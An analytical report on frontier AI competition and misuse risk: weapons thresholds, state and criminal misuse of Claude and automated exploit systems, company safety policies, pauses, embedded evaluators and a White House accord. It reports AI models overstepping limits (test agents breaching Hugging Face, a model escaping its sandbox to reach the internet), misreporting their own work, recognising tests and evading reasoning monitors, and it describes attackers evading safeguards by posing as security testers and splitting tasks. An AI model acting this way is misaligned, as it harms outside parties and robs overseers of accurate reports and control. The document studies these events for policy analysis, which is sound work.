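Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers non-novel weapons, such as a known disease or nerve agent, and is mainly about whether a model would significantly help people with only basic technical training. The second covers novel weapons, which could cause far more harm than past catastrophes, and is mainly about whether a model would help groups that already have experts and money.

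These thresholds require different evidence. A trial with novices helps assess the first, because it tests whether people without much training can carry out established procedures. It provides little evidence about the second, because an expert already knows how to work in a laboratory and may want help with ideas, designs or interpreting a failed experiment, which are tasks that models do well. Evaluators can't ethically ask volunteers to create a new weapon, so they have to use harmless substitutes and judge how similar these are to the real task.

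The distinction also affects how much a new model adds. If several available models already give novices significant help with known weapons, another model that does the same adds fairly little, although it may be cheaper or have weaker safeguards. The first model that could help an expert group design a novel weapon would be much more serious, because no earlier model could give that help. A company that defends a new release by pointing to existing models therefore has to say which kind of weapon it means.

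Companies sometimes add safeguards before anyone has measured how much a model helps attackers, as several did in 2025. Such a precaution does not prove that the model makes attacks easier, as critics of racing might argue, but developers cannot treat the lack of proof as evidence that it is safe.

### Why the cyber evidence is stronger

In cyber, evaluators have watched models complete the whole of a simulated attack. In biology, they have mostly tested knowledge or separate laboratory tasks.

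| | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | Models attack a simulated network alone | Novices do harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI |
| Newest models in that evidence | November 2026 | Mid-2025 |
| Main result | Every completed run by two newer models succeeded, every attempt by an older one failed | Almost no difference in completing the whole sequence |
| Comparison with an older model | Yes | No |
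| Comparison with people who had no model | No | Yes |
| Largest gap | Human defenders and the first break-in | Current models, expert users and too few successes |

The cyber tests show fairly clearly that in 2026 newer frontier models became able to complete attacks that older ones could not, and then to do so faster and more cheaply. How much this increases real damage depends on safeguards and defenders, which the tests largely left out. The biological trial can't show as clearly what frontier models add, but its weak result is no reason to assume that they add nothing.

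Evaluators can also test cyber skills much closer to when the results are useful than they can test biological skills. AISI ran Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched the model, and published the results on 1 December. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, developers had released more capable models than the ones the study's volunteers had used.

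## Attacks, accidents and military use on record

Real cases add to the evidence from capability tests, in which researchers tell a model to attack, by showing what people have done with models and how much damage followed. The push at the frontier is more to blame for a case if the attackers needed the newest model than if they could have used an older or freely downloadable one.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

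In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

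The spies told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. A person chose the target and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw or using stolen passwords. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the person spent two to ten minutes checking its work. At ten minutes of checking for every four hours of work, one person could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once.

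Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. That figure measures labour saved rather than uplift, since a state with plenty of trained hackers could have attacked the same organisations without Claude, though perhaps not all at once. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the spies had to check its claims.

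Anthropic does not say which version of Claude the group used, but it presents the case as an example of attackers exploiting "today's most advanced AI capabilities". The group did not need to steal or download a model, because it used Anthropic's own service until the company banned its accounts.

Anthropic then asks why it should keep developing models that people can misuse in this way. It answers that defenders need the same abilities, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. This argument would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. But it depends on defenders adopting the models as quickly and as well as attackers do, and one investigation by the model's own developer can't establish that they do.

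### Seven kinds of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and divides them into seven areas. The table gives one example from each area.

| Area | Who acted | What followed, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
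| Influence operations | A French advertising agency | It published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with little sign of real readers |
| Surveillance | A consultant probably working with Mali's intelligence service | He or she built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| Fraud | A Chinese app studio | More than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
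| Biological misuse | Researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service | They got help with research that could serve medicine or weapons, but no attack followed |
| Conventional weapons | A group in northern Yemen | It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Distillation | Alibaba and other Chinese developers | They copied some of Claude's abilities into their own models |

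The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Haiku and Sonnet are smaller and cheaper, but several of the Opus models were at or near the frontier when people misused them. Anthropic found no misuse of its more closely guarded Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. The safeguards on those models may have worked, but attackers may also have had less access to them or not needed them.

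Anthropic's broadest conclusion about cyberattacks is that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The best example is a single French-speaking activist who targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations in the spring of 2026 and broke into at least 14. The whole campaign ran on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist paid nothing for the AI. The activist also built a dark-web search site where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement.

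AI also helped professional spies. A Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrite it until they couldn't. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. In another operation, Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, ran an automated search of security equipment that found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

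More automated attacks were not always more harmful. Anthropic says a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. It tries to judge uplift by how much AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. Its claim that such campaigns would previously have required whole teams is a plausible expert judgement rather than a measurement.

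In biology, the help people received clearly depended on which model they used. Anthropic's filters limited a bird flu researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company believes gave mostly clerical help. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It regards the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, not as a sign that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

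One platform that served virologists automatically sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. A company's safeguards therefore protect the public less if its rivals do not match them. This is a better argument for a common standard than for weak safeguards, although a developer might excuse weak safeguards by saying that the researcher will get help elsewhere.

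### Attacks on newly repaired software

On 16 November 2026 Google published a new edition of its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google's analysts had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that turned software patches into attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

1. It compared the code of a popular web application before and after the developer repaired it.
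2. It used the difference to find the flaw that the developer had fixed.
3. It wrote a program to exploit that flaw.
4. It ran the program, which could still work against any website that had not installed the repair.

The server held data stolen from victims, and the operators seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) attributes the system to Russian speakers. Anthropic had also claimed a first a year earlier, but GTG-1002's operators approved each move from scouting to attack, while exploit_agent found and exploited flaws without human involvement. People still had to build exploit_agent, which is described as a "pilot" in a note in one of its files.

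Speed is valuable here because attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. If a company installs repairs 14 days after publication and attackers need ten days to work out an attack, the company is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days, even though the flaw is no worse.

John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told the Hindustan Times that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. Other findings fit this description. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers took over a cloud account and then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. Four days after two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software became public, attackers targeted hundreds of organisations, probably with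 help from a language model, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*.

Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* summarises a 2026 Google finding about a criminal attack on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google believed that AI had helped the criminals develop the attack, the first such case it had identified.

Zero-day attacks rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security, to 11 a month in 2026, according to IT-Administrator. August 2026 was unusual, with 22 attacks recorded, and Help Net Security compares that month alone with the 2025 average, which suggests that attacks almost tripled. The numbers of published flaws and attack programs both nearly doubled between January and August. Defenders also use AI to look for flaws, so some of that growth may come from them.

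AI has also produced many attacks that don't work. After the developers of PHP, a language used to build websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online but failed, and security staff had to check each one. The automated attack systems are also easy to notice because they generate unusual traffic and leave traces in their code, though Google expects them to become stealthier.

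### How far the newest models were to blame

The exploit_agent server was connected to several frontier models and several local ones, which run on a user's own computers. Nobody has published how much each contributed. If the local models could have done the work alone, withholding the frontier models would have made little difference. Researchers could check this by giving the same task, on test copies of the software, to the local models, last year's frontier models and the current ones.

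Mali's surveillance system also involved both kinds of model. It runs on local models, but its builder used Claude, a frontier model, to design and write the software, though a frontier model may not have been necessary even for that. Anthropic's ban therefore ended the builder's access to Claude without affecting the finished system.

Many attackers now use free software that organises the steps of an attack and passes them to whichever model they choose. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one such system, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, energy companies and others since at least August. A better model should make these systems more effective without extra work by the attackers. Criminals can also get good models cheaply. IT-Administrator reports that underground shops sell stolen access for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens. The owners of the stolen accounts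 pay for the usage, and their bills reached $1 million in the worst cases.

Attackers often use old flaws and stolen passwords, which suggests that many of them do not need abilities that only the newest model has. That weakens the claim that each new release causes a fresh wave of attacks. But frontier development still makes these attackers' work faster and cheaper, as the capability tests showed. Fixing flaws quickly would stop many of the recorded attacks, whichever model the attackers used.

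Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, makes responsibility for an attack harder to assign. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model trained this way could become more capable in biology or cyberattacks even when the training conversations contained little about either. An attack using a cheap downloadable model could therefore depend partly on capabilities from a frontier model that the attacker never used.

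### Accidents during tests

In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face with no malicious user involved. According to Khaama Press, OpenAI said the agents got in through exposed login details and software flaws. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their models.

According to the Breakthrough Journal, an American magazine generally optimistic about technology, OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat because some of their cheating went unnoticed in training and earned rewards. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured environment. It had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products.

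Testing without safeguards is useful, but a dangerous model can then be least restrained while its developer is examining it. Refusals, account bans and delayed releases are the main protections against misuse, but they did not help Hugging Face because the developer itself was running the model. A company that never released its model could still have such an accident.

Frontier development also leads to these accidents more directly than to most criminal cases, because developers run such tests on new models whose abilities they don't yet know. Anyone who argues that competition justifies going faster therefore has to count testing accidents among the risks. The known facts do not show that competition caused this accident, since a company without rivals might also secure its test environment badly. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal more about how the company made its decisions.

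Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special expertise in AI, think people have read far too much into such incidents. They argue that every prominent case involved models in tests meant to find their limits, as test flights do for aircraft, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They do not expect AI to act on motives of its own, and they consider harmful use by governments, criminals and other groups a far more obvious danger.

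They are right that a test with safeguards switched off is poor evidence about a public chatbot. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Tests should be run where a failure is unlikely to harm outsiders, and harm to another company is still worrying when it happens during a test. The condition of "reasonable safeguards" also excludes stolen models and open-weight models from which users have removed the refusals.

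### Armed forces

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. American newspapers reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's exact role remained secret, so we cannot tell whether it changed the outcome or the number of deaths, or whether an older model would have done as well.

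By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. Amodei refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep military contractors from using its models in their work for the Pentagon. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

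Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The dispute tests the claim that if a careful company refuses to supply the technology, someone else will. OpenAI stepped in very quickly, so Anthropic's refusal could not keep frontier models out of the armed forces. But OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If the wording is as strict as OpenAI claims, the company accepted limits close to those Anthropic had defended. How much these limits restrain the armed forces depends on contract terms and military decisions that outsiders can't fully check.

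Foreign weapons developers have also used Claude without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of human programmers to write guidance software, with separate copies for coding, research and review. Within hours of a failed rocket test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and by the time Anthropic banned the group, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

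A Chinese researcher, whom Anthropic links to military research institutes, used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default exercise to 12 targets in Taiwan. An Iranian user drew on public information to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces. Anthropic reports no attack resulting from either case.

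These cases complicate the competition argument. One reason for building frontier models in the United States is to keep military rivals from gaining an advantage, but some of those rivals' weapons researchers were using the American models. The side that builds a model first therefore can't count on being the only one to use it. This does not prove that the United States would be safer without the models, since its own armed forces also benefit from them and China has capable models of its own.

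Much of the autonomous targeting in Ukraine does not use frontier models, so pausing frontier development would not stop it. A typical drone relies on a small program that recognises objects in the camera's picture. The program has to run on a cheap, light computer inside the drone because enemy jamming can cut the connection to anything larger.

Frontier models can help people build autonomous weapons. Anthropic found a small team of Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They had trained a separate recognition program on footage of combat in Ukraine and planned to put a small language model on the drones. They designed the swarm to choose targets, including people, and to order a detonation without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and on circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that anyone used it in combat.

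### Terrorism and nine predictions

Terrorism is not one of Anthropic's seven areas. A mass-casualty attack made possible by AI, the most feared misuse, is still only a forecast. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its most important uses. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable tools, which also makes gradual change more likely than sudden change.

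An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to hire specialists in conventional terrorist attacks and to take these attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It warns that a major attack could lead to hasty regulation that slows American AI development and helps China. On this view, competition is a reason for caution, because a company that neglects misuse to stay ahead could make its country lose its lead.

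The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, takes the possibility of a catastrophic attack more seriously. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to find the decisions that allowed it. Stephen Casper and his three co-authors examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine predictions about how the first major attack may happen.

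The predictions are worded so that events could prove them wrong. Most warnings about terrorism can't be tested this way, since no event could refute a claim that AI "increases the risk". A hypothetical prediction about the kind of model attackers will use, for example, would fail if investigators found that they had used another kind. That finding would help settle whether the frontier or the later spread of open-weight models deserves more attention.

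Predictions about how an attack will happen cannot show how likely one is. All nine could remain untested if no attack occurs for ten years. An attack would provide only a single case, and several predictions could come true by luck or because they share an assumption. The predictions would be most useful if developers and governments acted on the mistakes the study identifies, but preventing an attack would also leave the predictions untested.

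### What self-reported cases leave out

Nearly everything known about the criminal cases comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic, for example, can see what people do with Claude but not what they do with a downloaded model on their own computers. Its records would therefore make attackers seem to depend on frontier services even if most of them had switched to open-weight models. Whether attackers depend on those services matters most for deciding how far the frontier is to blame, and the records are biased on that point.

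The companies also report only what they catch. In another study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. That is a much larger sample than a dozen case studies, but it leaves out attackers who never triggered an automated warning or drew an investigator's attention. The September 2026 cases are more selective still, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they are not typical. They can't show what share of users misuse Claude, or whether that share is rising.

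Maier (2026) notes in *AI in the Crosshairs* that Anthropic's account also serves as a defence of its products, for example by emphasising that attackers had not misused its newest and best-protected models. The account had no outside review, and Anthropic released technical traces of the attacks but not the full conversations. Google has a similar interest, since it recommends that organisations defend themselves with AI agents and sells tools for doing so. These interests do not make the cases false. Both companies also published embarrassing facts, and Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had let through requests they should have stopped.

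Attackers' own accounts can also be unreliable. The criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control its customers' car chargers, and Anthropic reports this only as their claim. With influence operations, Anthropic can watch people write an article but can't track it after publication, so it relies on outside research to estimate how many people read it.

An attack reported in several places may still have only one source. Otto, Help Net Security, IT-Administrator, the Hindustan Times and Khaama Press base their accounts of exploit_agent on Google's findings. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues hacking methods, has an entry on the GTG-1002 campaign, but its summary closely follows Anthropic's description.

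A few cases have better support. Microsoft published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to the Russian espionage group. Investigators from All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently identified the people behind it.

Investigators who start from the victim or the attacker's equipment can also avoid some of the bias in a developer's records. Google's analysts learned about exploit_agent from the attackers' server, so they could see that it used local models as well as frontier ones. If investigators recorded the exact models used in every such case, they could begin to measure how soon attackers start using a model after its release, and how often an older one would have worked.

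## How AI companies have behaved under competition

If competition weakens precautions, we would expect AI companies to loosen their safety rules and shorten their tests when rivals catch up. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and OpenAI rushed out a model in response to Google. But both companies also halted some training, and OpenAI cancelled a release, which would be surprising if they cared only about speed.

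### Anthropic's promise to pause

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dates from 2023. PC Gamer quotes the policy's original rule, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety work cannot keep up.

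Anthropic dropped that rule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy argues that the total risk depends on what several developers do, and that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

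| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | What Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Individuals and small teams do not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard |
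| Helping expert groups to make novel weapons | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | Even well-funded groups would be unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably, or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model |
| Automating or greatly speeding up the research of large expert teams | Ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, and outside review | No user, even one with a leading state's support, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee this alone |

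Anthropic promises least about the most powerful models, where theft or misuse would do the most harm.

This is the clearest documentary evidence that competition weakens safety promises, because Anthropic cites its rivals' conduct as the reason. It is weaker evidence that competition has reduced actual precautions. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so no rival had yet forced it to skip a particular test or safeguard. A company that finds a promise burdensome also has an incentive to blame its competitors.

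Companies may also promise less for legal reasons. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a cautious lawyer might advise publishing a vaguer one. This explanation is less likely for Anthropic, which says it deals with that law in separate documents.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on its own judgement of whether a model's benefits exceed its risks. He prefers an open change to a promise that Anthropic would have quietly broken. The new policy also added duties, including publishing a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but outsiders can't hold a company to this freedom as they could to a duty to pause.

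Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. It says it will follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead. Such restraint is weakest when the race is closest, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of fully informed teams.

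Conditional promises can still be useful, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if each company can see what the other is doing. If Anthropic and OpenAI each wait until they are confident that the other has met the standard, neither will go first.

### Careless rivals and hurried launches

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also allowed the company to relax some of its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

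The last condition prevents two companies with this rule from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. But a third company without such a rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. If a developer published an open-weight model that helps novices make a known biological weapon, OpenAI could argue that its own filters achieve little, since anyone can download the other model. OpenAI would have to announce any such change, so outsiders could at least see when it used the rule.

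The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that competition gives developers an incentive to spend less on testing and safeguards, and that there is limited evidence of how well most safety measures work in practice. The incentive makes shortcuts more likely, but it doesn't show that a company has taken one.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. Its sources, who knew the testing process, linked this to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both accounts could be true. Shorter tests can be as good as longer ones, but evaluators who have only a few days may miss an ability that takes weeks to find.

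Rivalry more clearly sped up the launch of GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* describes OpenAI rushing to respond in early December. Altman moved staff from less important projects, and the company released GPT-5.2 that month. He then said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures "less than feared", so OpenAI had hurried partly because it overestimated the threat. The article doesn't report that OpenAI skipped any safety tests, and moving staff may have been how it gained the time.

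### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI slowed down twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first slowdown. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that its coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, to train models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra six days after that run began.

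The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to train without internet access found a gap in the network's settings and consulted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. It then halted training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any other work in which those models used software tools.

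During that pause, which lasted 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them "move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The repairs suggest that the pause was more than symbolic, though most of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI.

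Anthropic also held back after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Business Today later reported a six-week delay to the training of Anthropic's next model.

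These pauses show that a company can stop alone despite competition. OpenAI stopped for 11 days without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research.

How much the pauses set OpenAI back is hard to measure. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the two companies' best models were about level in November. This is what one would expect if the pauses had reduced OpenAI's lead. But Zvi suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up in ability and resources, so OpenAI might have lost the lead anyway.

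### The model OpenAI shelved and the one it released

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports two problems that were worse than in GPT-6 Astra. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

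OpenAI announced this the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products and where it competes with Anthropic for customers. The decision was therefore a commercial sacrifice, but it was also in OpenAI's interest, because a business can't rely on a model that misreports its own work.

OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and expected them to be more capable too. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of the models it was releasing instead of the one it had shelved. OpenAI has not said publicly how much of GPT-6.2 Astra came from the shelved model.

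According to the passages Zvi quotes from the report, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. Good scores are less reassuring if the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved model.

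OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into doing things they would normally refuse. It adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, which Zvi says partly solved the problem. It also gave only a small group of separately approved users access to the version that refuses fewer cyber requests.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, in addition to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, however, mainly advertises the model's quality and price. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for it than for GPT-6 Astra, and says it scores 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

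The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have appeared in October, delayed OpenAI's next flagship model by two to seven weeks. OpenAI still released three models at its highest cyber risk level within 11 weeks, starting with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and including GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now prepares safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage) and that its new requirements slow its releases. The requirements may have done so, but the release dates alone can't show by how much.

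### Outside evaluators

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies had signed agreements by mid-November, but the terms differ. OpenAI had already run a short trial in the summer with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation that studies AI safety.

| Arrangement | Staff | Access | Right to publish |
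|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One person from each | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A broad summary, with no right to reveal what OpenAI had removed |
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can object in public |
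| Apollo Research at OpenAI, signed 16 November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's team at Anthropic already has equipment, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI has also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

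The summer trial shows why giving external evaluators this kind of access is useful. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

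Competition has made the companies less open with evaluators. Both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets. OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe it did so because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this, and no public evidence settles it.

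Evaluators may also have commercial ties to the company they assess. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that companies should avoid such arrangements.

Evaluators could also help companies slow down together, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but the current agreements mostly serve another purpose. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Its findings could make those models safer without giving Anthropic any reason to believe OpenAI has slowed down.

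### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four things each company agreed to do:

1. Monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, including any cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking other systems unintentionally.
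2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length, including the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now the accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder attended the meeting, but neither company signed.

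A common promise could remove one excuse for cutting corners, because a company that pays for audits is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors pay too. But each company chooses its own auditor, so none can be sure that its competitors' auditors are as strict as its own. None of the four steps limits how fast a company may train models, or requires it to stop if an auditor finds a problem. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

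### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also called the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

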